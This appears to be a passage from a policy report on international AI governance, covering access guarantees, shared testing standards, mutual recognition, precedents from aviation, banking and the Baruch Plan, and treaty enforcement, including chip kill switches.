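**Guaranteed service** is the cheapest option and the quickest to arrange because it uses existing models and data centres. A company's promise alone offers little protection. RUSI notes that Microsoft has pledged to go to court if any government orders it to suspend service in Europe, but a company usually has to obey an order while it sues. The French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) argues that hosting on French soil would not stop a cutoff of American services either, though it may help in negotiations with Washington. The supplier's government therefore has to make the promise.

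The nuclear industry has gone further by keeping a reserve. A bank of low-enriched uranium, which opened in Kazakhstan in 2019 under the IAEA's control, holds up to 90 tonnes, enough to run a large reactor for about three years. A member in good standing with the inspectors can buy from it if a supplier cuts it off for political reasons. Donors, including the United States, the European Union and the investor Warren Buffett, paid the roughly $150 million cost. Several developing countries at first suspected a plan to talk them out of enriching uranium themselves, so the agency made clear that users would keep that right.

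An AI reserve would be a copy of a model's weights held in a neutral country, ready to run if the supplier suspended service without good cause. Developers are unlikely to deposit their newest models, because a single theft would permanently end their control over them. They might deposit the model before last, which would keep hospitals and ministries running during a dispute.

**Pooled compute** means that neighbouring states share the machines on which they train or run models. Euronews (2026) suggested that Europe might pool computing power with countries such as Britain, Canada and Japan as "a sort of AI insurance policy". The amount available is limited. October 2025 data show that the G7 countries other than the United States had about 79,000 chips equivalent to Nvidia's H100, against 1,079,000 in the United States and 231,000 in China. A 100-day training run on all 79,000 would reach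 about 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP by the arithmetic used earlier. Five planned European "gigafactories", each with over 100,000 chips, could reach about 1.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP in the same time.

No government would give up all its machines for 100 days, so members would have to agree on who uses them first when everyone wants them, most likely during a cutoff. The French council also warns that new data centres in France will do little for independence if American companies use most of their capacity. Because the chips are American, the US Commerce Department could stop the next shipment with the same kind of letter it sent to Anthropic, though chips already installed would keep working.

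**Funded open models** give countries the most secure access, because nobody can take back a file that a country has already copied. A sponsor pays once and everyone benefits, which tempts governments to wait for someone else to pay. The Swiss Apertus model shows that public institutions can do this at modest scale, and Chinese companies already give away models only months behind the best models on sale. However, if the limits described in the previous section forbid publishing the most dangerous models, they remove this fallback at the level where countries most fear exclusion. Drafters who want that ban will probably have to guarantee countries service from models too dangerous to publish, and leave open models as the fallback below that level.

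**Joint development** is the most ambitious option. In November 2025, 29 researchers and policy specialists, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, set out a plan for it in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), published by the University of Oxford. The plan is for "bridge powers", countries with real talent, data and computing but too little of each to stay at the frontier alone. These countries must now either depend on foreign systems or grow weaker without them. Under the plan, they would build a frontier model together in a few core facilities.

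The argument for pooling is that training a model costs the same however many countries use it, while the cost of running it grows with the number of users, so each country can pay for its own use. Abecassis and colleagues project that a leading training run will cost about $6.6 billion in 2028 and a leading cluster of chips about $20.6 billion. Ten equal partners would each pay about $2 billion for one cluster. But leading developers may build several in a year, and American companies alone planned to spend over $300 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025.

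Members could contribute money, computing, data or staff, much as countries contribute to CERN, the European physics laboratory, and receive licences in proportion. Each would have to share trade secrets with the others, accept a model shaped by their common rules, and probably stop favouring its own national developer. Appointed managers, overseen by the member states, would make most decisions so that the project could move quickly.

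Abecassis and colleagues accept that importing models or adopting open ones costs little at first, but argue that only a partnership can reach the frontier and protect sovereignty at a manageable cost. Some of their evidence is weak. They report that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. That count includes people who left years ago for well-paid jobs in California, and a researcher's birthplace is a poor guide to whether they would go back. Other joint projects have moved slowly. The 35 countries building ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in France, signed their agreement in 2006 and planned to switch it on in 2016. They now plan to do so in 2034. Abecassis and colleagues also concede that their blueprint assumes continued access to advanced chips, many of them from American companies, so the US government could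 slow the project at the start.

The plan would add one more capable developer, which would have strong reasons to resist limits on frontier AI until it caught up. But if the plan replaced half a dozen national programmes, inspectors would have fewer sites to monitor, and a government with a share in a good model would have less to fear from signing an agreement on limits.

### An access guarantee and its exception

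A guarantee that a supplier might plausibly sign could read like this:

*The supplier state shall ensure that users in a partner state can buy every listed AI service in the same version, and on the same terms, as its own users. It shall give 90 days' notice before any restriction. It may restrict access without notice where it considers this necessary to protect its essential security interests. The partner state shall prevent use by excluded persons and shall report serious misuse within 48 hours.*

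The third sentence can cancel the generous-looking terms of the first two. The order of 12 June would have been lawful under this text, because Commerce considered the restriction necessary and the words "it considers" leave that judgement to the supplier alone. "Essential security interests" is not defined, so it might cover a jailbreak, a trade dispute or an ally's purchase of Chinese equipment. The exception requires no evidence and has no end date. Meanwhile, the partner state would still owe its reports within 48 hours.

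The wording comes from world trade law, where governments have already tested it. In 2018 the United States cited national security when it put tariffs on steel, including steel from its allies. A World Trade Organization panel ruled against the tariffs in 2022, and the United States replied that it would not let such panels decide what its security required.

A narrower exception might replace the third sentence:

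*It may restrict access without notice only if an agreed test shows that a service gives its users a listed dangerous capability. The restriction shall apply equally to users in both states. It shall lapse after 14 days unless three evaluators, one from each state and a third chosen by those two, confirm the result.*

Under this version, Commerce would have had to show what the Amazon technique made possible. If Anthropic's tests were sound, the evaluators would probably have found no dangerous capability, and the order would have lapsed on 26 June. An order aimed only at foreigners would have been a breach from the start. The equality rule also discourages governments from using the exception without good reason, since they would have to switch off their own banks' software too.

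A determined supplier could still get around the guarantee. On 26 June Commerce exempted a list of trusted American organisations, so the guarantee would need to let a partner's hospitals and network defenders qualify for any such list by the same criteria. It would also have to cover informal pressure, because in the same month OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request, without a formal order. And because the guarantee protects only "listed" services, a supplier could leave its best models unlisted and offer allies only older ones.

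Washington would object to showing its evidence to a foreign evaluator, and more strongly to letting two outsiders outvote its own evaluator. If the supplier insists on judging its own security, partners can still ask for written reasons within a week, an automatic end date that only a fresh decision can extend, and a promise to keep the previous generation of models running while the restriction lasts. Washington would give up very little by making that last promise. In June, customers could fall back on Anthropic's older models because the order named only two models, but Commerce was free to name more.

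## Adopting common standards for testing and reporting

The narrower exception to an access guarantee works only if the supplier and its partners already accept the same test. They usually don't, because each government chooses its own tests, danger levels and reporting forms. A common standard would take away some of that choice, but a test result or incident report from one country would then mean the same thing in another.

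### What would have to match

Governments would first have to count compute in the same way. Chips sometimes repeat calculations to save memory, and counting the repeats can add about a third to a training run's total. A run of 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP without the repeats comes to 1.2 × 10²⁵ with them, so the counting rule alone can determine whether a model crosses the European Union's 10²⁵ threshold.

States can fairly easily agree on which capabilities to test, such as help with biological weapons, cyberattack and escape from human control, but agreeing on how to test them is harder. Suppose a model breaks into a practice network on 30% of its attempts. An institute that allows one attempt reports 30%, while one that allows ten and counts any success reports 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97%. A common method therefore has to fix the number of attempts, the tools, the computing power the model may use and the scoring.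 It also has to account for chance. On a test of 100 tasks, a score of 45% has a margin of error of about ten points either way, which is too wide to show that the model is below a danger level of 50%.

Incident categories need similar care, because an intrusion that European developers have promised to report can fall outside California's definition. Model documentation is less contentious. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* describes a European template for summarising training data. An international form could add total compute, tests and known weaknesses.

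Every party has a stake in how well the others protect their model weights, because thieves will target the developer with the weakest security. In 2024, researchers at the RAND Corporation proposed five security levels, ranging from protection against amateurs to protection against the most capable states. A treaty could require a given level for a given class of model and let each country choose how to reach it, which would also keep the details of its defences out of a shared document.

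### Four legal routes

| Route | What the state gives up | Who has the last word |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary methods | Little beyond staff time | Each state |
| Mutual recognition of test results | Its own test of foreign models | The foreign institute, unless the state suspends recognition |
| Common standard written into national law | Different rules at home | The national legislature |
| Binding standards that a common body updates | Control over future changes | The common body, subject to any opt-out |

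Britain and Norway took the least demanding route on 12 November 2026. The UK Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) commits their institutes to explore sharing best practice on security, testing and evaluation. It creates no legal rights or obligations, so either country can stop at any time.

Mutual recognition means that one country accepts another's test result as if it were its own. This can take a long time to arrange. The European Union and the United States signed an agreement in 1998 that covered inspections of medicine factories, but the American regulator did not recognise the inspectors of every EU country until July 2019, after assessing them country by country. It took this long even though the governments were friendly and factory inspection was already a mature discipline.

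A state that writes a common standard into its law must decide how to handle changes to that standard. If the law refers to the 2026 edition, the legislature must approve each update. If it refers to the standard "as amended", the people who write the standard can change the law. World trade rules already push governments to base their technical regulations on international standards, but those rules concern goods, and a hosted AI model is probably a service.

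### Civil aviation: binding unless a state says otherwise

In November 1944 delegates from 52 states met in Chicago to plan civil aviation after the war. They couldn't agree on who could fly which commercial routes, and left most of that to later deals between governments. Their convention begins by recognising each state's complete sovereignty over its airspace, and it exempts military aircraft. But the states did pool the power to set technical standards on subjects such as airworthiness, pilots' licences and air traffic control.

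The council of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) adopts these standards by a two-thirds vote. The council has 36 members, so 24 governments can write a rule for all 193 parties, and it takes effect unless a majority of the parties register disapproval. Article 38 makes this easier to accept by letting a state keep a different rule if it cannot comply or thinks the difference necessary, as long as it notifies ICAO immediately. When the council amends a standard, a state that won't change its own rules to match has 60 days to notify ICAO.

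Opting out can lead to restrictions on a country's airlines abroad, because other states need not accept its certificates if its requirements fall below the minimum standards. In early 2015 ICAO's auditors found serious weaknesses in Thailand's safety oversight, and Japan and South Korea stopped Thai airlines from adding flights. Thailand rebuilt its regulator, and ICAO lifted its public warning in October 2017.

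An AI agreement could use the same design, with standards that bind a country unless it gives public notice that it is opting out. Other governments would then know where its tests differ from theirs, provided that it reported the differences honestly and promptly (many states have been slow to report theirs to ICAO). But the aviation system relies on the threat that countries will turn away aircraft, and a similar threat would be weaker for AI, because Japan could ban a badly tested model and still be attacked by someone using it abroad.

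Aviation is stricter over the high seas, where no state is sovereign and the convention allows no differences from its rules of the air. Drafters of an AI agreement would want a similar rule for tests of whether a model can help with cross-border attacks, but states would probably accept it only for a very short list of tests.

### Global banks after 2008

Stauffacher considers bank regulation a closer match for AI than aviation regulation is. In November 2011 the Financial Stability Board, which brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators from the major economies, named 29 banks whose failure would endanger the global financial system. These banks had to hold extra capital, accept closer supervision and plan how they could fail in an orderly way.

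The Basel Committee, a group of bank supervisors, devised the scoring. Broadly, a bank's score is its average share of the total for the world's largest banks in five categories, which are size, links to other banks, how hard its services would be to replace, complexity and cross-border business. A bank with a 3% share in each category scores 300 points, and banks scoring 130 or more go on the list. A bank with 300 points must hold extra capital equal to 1.5% of its risk-weighted assets, or $15 billion if it has $1 trillion of them. Supervisors may also add a bank on their own judgement. The European Commission has a comparable power over AI. It can designate a model as posing systemic risk because of its test results or number of users, whatever its training compute.

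Because the score is relative, the threshold moves as the banks grow. A relative threshold for AI would not go out of date the way a fixed compute figure does. However, it could stop covering a dangerous model merely because better ones had appeared.

Several features made the banking rules easier to accept. The Basel Committee's decisions have no legal force, so each country wrote them into its own law, and the supervisor in a bank's home country took the lead in applying them. The rules are minimums, so the United States could set a stricter surcharge for its own banks. The committee had admitted China, India and Brazil in 2009, before it agreed on the new rules. When the Financial Stability Board later required the biggest banks to issue debt that could absorb losses, it gave banks based in emerging economies, all of them Chinese, six more years to comply.

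This softness also let governments fall short. In 2014 the committee's reviewers judged the European Union's capital rules materially non-compliant, and the EU faced no penalty. The same committee had also agreed capital and liquidity minimums for internationally active banks in general in 2010, so Stauffacher oversimplifies in claiming that the world governed only the systemic tier. Supervisors could do all this quickly because a catastrophe had just frightened them and banks already published audited accounts. AI regulators have had no comparable shock, and they are still working out how to measure what they regulate.

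### The network of AI institutes

Most of the joint work on measurement takes place in a network of government institutes founded in November 2024. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. It began as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a name that fits its narrower focus on how to test models.

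The members have run three joint tests. The second, in February 2025, examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The department's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) describes the third, published that July, which tested AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyberattack. The United States, whose companies build most of the leading models, does not appear in the department's account of the second test or in the list of participants in the third test published by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI).

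AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out eight points of agreement that the members reported after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025. Evaluators should decide what they are testing for before they begin, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat them, and state how uncertain the results are. They should also decide whether to measure a model's best possible performance or its performance in ordinary use. The 30% and 97% in the earlier example could both be correct measurements of different things.

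In 2026 the network completed its first guidance document, which covers test settings, scoring and how to draw out a model's full abilities. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says this should make results easier to compare. But the guidance is not binding, so no member has to accept another's results. Members have not agreed on how much evaluators should disclose. Canada's institute argues for disclosing aims and methods but withholding dangerous test material. That seems right, but it means a foreign regulator would have to accept a result on biological weapons without seeing the test questions.

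### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, has written the first binding international treaty on AI. It opened for signature in September 2024 but isn't in force. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* lists 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan, but only one ratification, by the European Union on 15 May 2026. According to the Council of Europe, the treaty needs five ratifications, three of them from the Council's member states. The European Union isn't a member state, so at least four more signatories have to ratify, including three member states.

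The Council of Europe's AI treaty (2024) sets principles such as transparency and accountability but leaves much to each government. A party does not have to apply the treaty to activities that protect its national security interests, though those activities must still respect international law. The treaty entirely excludes national defence and most research on systems not yet available for use. Each party also decides how to deal with private companies. Norway and the European Union will apply the treaty's principles to them, while Ukraine has chosen "other appropriate measures".

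Francesca Fanucci of the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, quoted in SecurityWeek, doubted that anyone could enforce the treaty's principles because they are so broad and full of caveats. Her criticism is fair for frontier AI, because the research exemption excludes much of the period before release, when safety tests are most useful. The exemptions meant that governments gave up little by signing the treaty, yet hardly any have ratified it. Asking governments to give up less sovereignty does not secure a commitment if they see little benefit in making one.

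### How far the European Union has gone

The 27 EU countries have pooled more authority over AI than any other group of states. Article 88 of the AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 88 Enforcement of the Obligations of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, gives the European Commission exclusive power to supervise and enforce the duties of providers of general-purpose models. So a French regulator that suspects Mistral of breaking these rules can only ask the Commission to act. The Commission's *Recital 162* justifies this as the best use of expertise held at EU level.

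Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, require companies to reduce risks, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). According to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, the rules cover any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever it is based, and refusing to supply information is itself an offence.

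The European Commission's procedural rules, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), let officials ask a company for source code, model weights and every level of access that its own employees have. They can also make the company switch off the logs that would show what the officials tested. In urgent cases, they can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there appears to be a breach.

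The companies get some protection in return. They have at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings, and outside experts must keep the companies' secrets. Before appointing an expert, the Commission must consider any contract the expert has had with the developer in at least the past 12 months.

EU Monitor notes that member states kept control of national security and that the act excludes systems used only for that purpose. Member states had also shared a court and a single market for decades, and most had no frontier developer to protect. But in November 2023 France, Germany and Italy, which had ambitions in the field, opposed binding rules for these models and proposed codes of conduct instead. The European Union therefore shows what authority states can pool when they already trust common institutions, but it is weak evidence about what Washington and Beijing might accept.

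Regulators also need staff to use their legal powers. The Commission's AI Office has 145 staff, including 34 working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). The Commission has asked for 38 more. An office this small has good reason to want other countries' test results.

### A British test accepted in Japan

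Suppose Britain and Japan both require a test of a model's cyberattack and biological-weapons abilities before release, and have agreed to recognise each other's results. A London developer gives Britain's AISI a model on 1 March 2027. AISI finishes testing on 31 March and sends a short report to Japan's AI Safety Institute, which has 14 days to object. It doesn't, so the model can go on sale in Japan on 14 April without being tested there.

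| Authority | What it gives up | What it has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Britain's institute | Freedom to change its method alone, and some privacy, since Japan may audit its work | That Japan will protect what it learns and test Japanese models just as strictly |
| Japan's institute | Its own test before release, and direct access to the model | That AISI is skilled, that it does not favour a British company, and that the developer will release the model AISI tested |

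A fingerprint of the weights can settle whether the model is the same one. Skill and impartiality are harder to prove from a distance, and an agreement would need some way to check them:

*Each party shall accept, without a new test, a report by another party's listed institute that a model is below an agreed danger level, if the institute used the current common method and the weights are unchanged. A party may re-test one model in five, chosen at random. It may suspend acceptance for 60 days if it gives the other party evidence that a report was wrong.*

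If AISI wrongly cleared three models in a year, Japan would have a 49% chance (1 − 0.8³) of re-testing at least one of them.

The developer benefits most from a system like this. If all ten members of the network wanted to run their own test, the developer would have to give ten institutes access to its model. If each institute had a 1% chance of a leak, the chance of at least one leak would be nearly 10%.

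Dropping the second test raises the risk of missing a dangerous ability, though perhaps by less than it seems. If each institute misses a dangerous ability 10% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, both miss it only 1% of the time. But institutes that use the same method tend to miss the same things. If a flaw in the method accounts for half of the misses, both institutes miss the danger about 5% of the time, so the second test halves the risk when it might have cut it by nine-tenths. Common standards make recognition easier but a repeat test less useful. Japan might get more from its random re-tests if it were allowed to use its own method.

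It should also keep one short test for every model. A model's ability to attack a computer network probably depends little on where the model is sold, but a safeguard that works in English may fail in Japanese. AISI reports that the network's members agree safeguards can work differently across languages and cultures.

### Whose standards

Any standard reflects somebody's values. *AI Diplomacy for a Multipolar World* (Heijmans, Högklint and Gomes, 2026) points out that Chinese rules require AI-generated content to reflect "socialist core values", while an American executive order tries to keep "woke" AI out of the federal government. No test of whether a model gives good answers would satisfy both governments. But neither wants amateurs to make pathogens, and a test of whether a model can help them do so can leave political content to national law. Tests for fairness or bias are much harder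 to separate from politics, so drafters should leave them out of a common standard.

Smaller companies complain that large developers can afford both to comply with standards and to staff the committees that write them. If the required tests cost $2 million per model, that is 0.02% of revenue for a company earning $10 billion and 10% for one earning $20 million. Requiring the tests only above a high threshold would exempt most small companies. A public institute could run and pay for the tests for the few small developers near the frontier.

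The United States objects to foreign rules for American companies. Soares reports that President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies after the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law. Washington also wants influence over methods. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which is part of NIST, said in February that it would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network (NIST, 2026). It already has some influence, since the network's guidance builds on a NIST document.

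Mutual recognition would meet much of the American objection, because an American institute would test American models. EU law already provides part of the legal basis. The European Commission's *Recital 127* calls for the Commission to pursue recognition agreements with other countries, and the European Commission's *Article 39* allows foreign bodies to carry out assessments under such agreements. However, these provisions cover high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, so the EU would have to extend them to general-purpose models. Washington would also have to offer a test that the Commission would accept in place of its own inspections. The Commission is unlikely to accept current federal testing of American models, because it is largely voluntary.

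China is outside the network, and Heijmans and colleagues observe that it seeks global influence through standard-setting, as the United States does. The Chinese government has little reason to adopt methods that the network's ten members wrote without it. The banking precedent suggests giving China a seat before settling the rules. China already has a seat at the International Organization for Standardization, but a standard there commonly takes about three years, by which time a test written for today's models would be useless. That organisation is better suited to things that change slowly, such as how to count compute or format an incident report. American and Chinese evaluators could work out the tests directly with each other, starting with the exchange of testing practices that Bessent has proposed.

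Poorer states have the weakest position. Kenya is the network's only African member, and Latin America and South Asia have no members. Stauffacher wants richer countries to fund developing countries' experts in technical standards bodies, with lasting representation in Geneva. The Chicago Convention goes further by reserving some seats on ICAO's council to ensure that every major region is represented. Tanner and colleagues list a stronger position in emerging international rules among the main reasons governments pursue sovereign AI, so a real vote on those rules might remove one reason to build a national model.

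A vote on standards is of little use to a government that has nobody who can judge a test report. Neighbouring countries could share one institute, accept foreign test results for most of the dangerous capabilities, and use their own staff to test safeguards in languages that the big developers neglect.

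## Giving powers to an international body, enforcing the rules and leaving the agreement

A shared institute can warn a government that a model is dangerous, but it cannot make the government act. A treaty that limits AI development needs more than advice, because somebody has to lower the limits as algorithms improve, order inspections and decide whether a state has cheated. If the parties give these decisions to a common body, each loses some control over what it agreed to, and how much depends largely on the voting rules.

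### What the body decides, and who can block it

States concede little to a body that only advises, since they can ignore it and suffer only some embarrassment. Letting the body change thresholds is a larger concession, because a state that accepted a ceiling of 10²⁶ FLOP could later be bound by one of 10²⁵. If the body can order inspections, a state must let foreign inspectors into its buildings at times it did not choose.

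A body with the power to halt projects can interrupt work already under way. In the earlier example, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP used chips worth about $900 million. If those chips last four years, a 30-day halt wastes about $18 million of their value, though falling a month behind a rival would probably do more harm. States would concede most to a body that owned the technology, because they would have no frontier programmes of their own.

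*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, proposes almost the same limits as the treaty by Scher and colleagues but a very different international body.

| Decision | Scher and colleagues | If Anyone Builds It |
|---|---|---|
| Who sits on the council | The United States and China, who may add others | The five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states |
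| Emergency change to a threshold | The director-general alone, for 30 days | The same |
| Keeping that change | Every council member must agree | A majority of those voting, which could be six states |
| Inspecting a suspected site | Every council member must agree | A majority of the council |
| Amending the treaty | Every council member must agree, and other parties have no vote | Any party can block it |

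Under majority voting, China would need the support of seven other members to block an inspection. Under the Scher draft, China and the United States could each block one alone, so both would give up much less by joining. Other members would give up more, because amendments take effect once the council agrees. The United States and China could therefore change Brazil's obligations without Brazil's consent.

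The veto also protects a country that breaks the treaty. China, for example, would have to consent to a surprise inspection of a Chinese site and to any finding that it had broken the treaty. Scher and colleagues partly make up for this by having the two powers run their own verification and giving both everything the common body learns. But neither could get an official finding against the other without its consent. Excluding the accused country from the vote would not help, because the council has only two members and the accuser would decide alone. For inspections, negotiators could copy the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council vote to stop it.

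The emergency power needs tighter drafting in both texts. Neither prevents the director-general from issuing the same change again on day 31. Under the Scher draft, both powers must also agree to dismiss the director-general, so either could block the dismissal if it liked the changes.

### The Baruch Plan

On 14 June 1946, the United States offered to put atomic energy under international ownership. Bernard Baruch presented the plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission in a speech reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946). An International Atomic Development Authority would own or manage all atomic activities that could threaten world security. It would also control the supply of uranium and thorium, license and inspect harmless uses, and have the sole right to research atomic explosives. Baruch argued that this would make inspection easier, because any dangerous plant the Authority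 did not run would be an unmistakable sign of cheating.

Most of this came from a report by a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, written with help from the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, that report relied on openness and cooperation instead of immediate punishment. Baruch added automatic penalties, which went much further than Acheson and Lilienthal had recommended, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2005). The UN Charter let each of the five great powers veto a penalty, but Baruch insisted that "there must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements". He said that a country that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months, leaving too little time for debate.

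The Soviet Union had few allies in the United Nations and could expect to lose most votes, so the veto was its main protection there. Time's *International Faces to the Sun* reported that other delegates privately called Baruch's clause "unrealistic". Punishing a great power for building a bomb would probably have meant war, whatever the voting rules, so Baruch was asking Moscow for a large formal concession that would have made the threat of punishment only slightly more believable.

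The order of steps caused as much trouble. Under Baruch's plan, the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and hand over its know-how only once the controls were working. By then the Soviet Union would have opened its territory, revealed its uranium deposits and given up its own programme. Baruch also made the American promise "subject of course to our constitutional processes", so the Senate could still have rejected it. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed roughly the reverse. His plan, quoted in a telegram from Smith, the American ambassador in Moscow, was to ban atomic weapons and destroy existing stocks, which would have required the Americans to disarm before anyone had shown that the controls worked. According to OSTI, the US Energy Department's scientific information office, Washington refused, with Soviet troops in Europe and its own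 army going home.

At the end of December the commission approved Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to a newspaper report reproduced in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. Gromyko repeated his objection to losing the veto. The plan had failed by early 1947, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949.

The Baruch Plan might have failed even with better terms. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call the failure "overdetermined" because mistrust had been growing since early 1945 and US and Soviet interests conflicted around the world. They think the US administration had given up whatever hope it had of an agreement by mid-1946. Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable, according to the University of Maryland Digital Archive's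 *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*. The talks broke down over the veto and the order of steps, but both governments may have been looking for a reason to refuse.

An AI treaty could reduce the risk of conceding first by splitting the exchange into matched steps. Suppose each side's whole concession is worth 100 to the other. A state that concedes everything first stands to lose 100 if its rival backs out, but if they alternate in ten equal steps, it risks only 10 at a time. This works well for switching off chips but badly for secrets, because a state cannot reveal a tenth of a training method, or take it back if the talks fail.

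### An international monopoly on advanced AI

A modern version of Baruch's Authority would be the only organization allowed to train the most advanced models, and would give its members access to them. Emery-Xu and colleagues think the idea deserves another look, and suggest that the organization might control the supply chain for advanced chips and keep its training methods secret. Companies and universities could continue to do much other work, including writing code and analysing data.

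The main argument for a monopoly is that it needs less intrusive monitoring. Under a cap on training compute, inspectors must find out what each large data centre is doing. If a single organization may train large models, inspectors only have to make sure that nobody else can. Members would stop racing each other, and an outsider might not try to compete if the organization was far enough ahead. AI may also suit a monopoly better than nuclear technology did, because its economies of scale already favour a few large developers.

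But the monitoring argument is weaker for AI than it was for uranium. The organization could treat any uranium plant outside its control as a violation, whereas a data centre that runs AI models for customers is legal and can also train a model. The organization would therefore have to run those data centres too, or inspectors would still have to check what the chips were doing. Emery-Xu and colleagues accept that somebody would still have to track chips. They add that staying ahead would not be enough if even modest AI systems helped people make biological weapons.

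An organization with the world's only advanced AI would also be extremely powerful. It might seize power itself, or a group of states might capture it and shut out the rest. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect countries of the Global South to hesitate for that reason. They describe two safeguards. Several governments could each hold a digital key that is required to start any training run, or the organization could put its data centre where any major power could destroy it. A government may well be more willing to let a rival hold a key to a shared facility than to one of its own. The threat of destruction is cruder, and it protects only countries with the missiles to carry it out.

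Ownership is a further obstacle. The American government already owned its atomic programme in 1946, but private companies now develop most AI, and the US Constitution would require Washington to compensate them for anything it took. Zaidi and Dafoe also point out that extra nuclear weapons add little once a country can survive an attack and strike back. They see no comparable point at which better AI stops being useful, so a state would be giving up more.

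Emery-Xu and colleagues think it is too early to say whether a monopoly, verified limits or a non-proliferation regime would work best, but they consider non-proliferation the most feasible multilateral option. Governments that do not trust each other seem unlikely to choose a monopoly as their first agreement. It is more plausible later, and Scher and colleagues suggest a jointly monitored AI project as one possible condition for lifting their proposed ban.

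### Penalties and kill switches

The mildest penalty is to take away benefits. Suspending guaranteed access to foreign models would immediately affect a country that relies on them, and the supplier could restore access within hours. Chip restrictions take longer to have an effect because the chips a country already has keep working. Both penalties are far weaker against the two leading powers. The United States supplies the models and most of the chip designs, and it has already used part of the chip threat against China, which has faced American controls since 2022.

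Between these two states, the most believable penalty for breaking the agreement is that the other side will resume its own programme. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) assumes that great powers would comply mainly to protect their reputations. That motive is weak in a government that expects AI to make it dominant.

The Scher draft at least sets short deadlines. An accused state must acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. The council may then impose more monitoring, make the state give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend the use of force. The United States and China can each block all four measures, so only other parties are at risk of them.

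Hardware could let states impose a penalty without a vote. Scher and colleagues describe, but do not adopt, "mutual killswitches" inside large chip clusters, which would let American and Chinese officials permanently shut off each other's machines. Alternatively, new chips could require regular approval from several governments and stop working if any one of them withheld it. States could also put important data centres in other countries, which could confiscate them. All three would discourage cheating, because a state that broke the ceiling would soon have fewer chips to train on.

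Remote shutdown mechanisms would also let a rival turn off the computers that run a country's banks and hospitals. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year that a false alarm, a hacker or a political quarrel triggers a shutdown. The chance of at least one shutdown in ten years is then 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. Monthly approvals are safer than an instant switch because they leave time to talk, and the parties could require them only for clusters big enough for a forbidden training run. The parties could also require a third country to agree to any shutdown, though each side would then worry that the third country might refuse when it mattered. None of these measures affects chips that a state has hidden.

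### Force and states outside the agreement

Article XII of the Scher draft lets any party take "protective actions" against a state that is developing superintelligence or is about to. These include cyberattacks, the seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. Except in emergencies, the party must first try milder measures such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. The action must be necessary and proportionate, and the attacker must publish its aims and the conditions under which it will stop. It may not annex territory or overthrow a government. Other parties promise not to retaliate or treat the action as aggression. The council reviews the action only afterwards, and an attacker that sits on the council can veto any criticism. The annotated treaty has nearly the same article, but a majority of its council could condemn the attack.

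Both texts apply this to states that never joined. They also presume that anyone who exceeds the training limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. Suppose Switzerland stayed outside and trained another model like Apertus, which took about six times the permitted compute. Nobody thinks Apertus is dangerous, and bombing a Swiss computer centre would be disproportionate. But under a treaty it had rejected, Switzerland would have to prove that it was not trying to build superintelligence.

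The MIRI Technical Governance Team, the group behind the Scher draft, defends this by arguing that one reckless project anywhere could kill everyone. If only cautious countries stopped, reckless ones would overtake them, and fear of this might keep cautious countries from joining. The team would first offer countries outside the agreement reasons to join, such as access to the coalition's computers, technical help and cost-sharing. Countries that still refused would face bans on their AI services and get no advanced chips. Researchers who moved to those countries to continue forbidden work would risk arrest.

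The team expects most of the effect to come from the chip ban. American companies design most AI chips, and making them depends on TSMC, ASML and the three companies that dominate the supply of the necessary memory. A country outside the coalition could not replace that supply chain quickly, and its existing chips would wear out. Better algorithms would gradually make those chips more useful, but the team thinks a country with few chips would need many years of research to cancel out the coalition's advantage.

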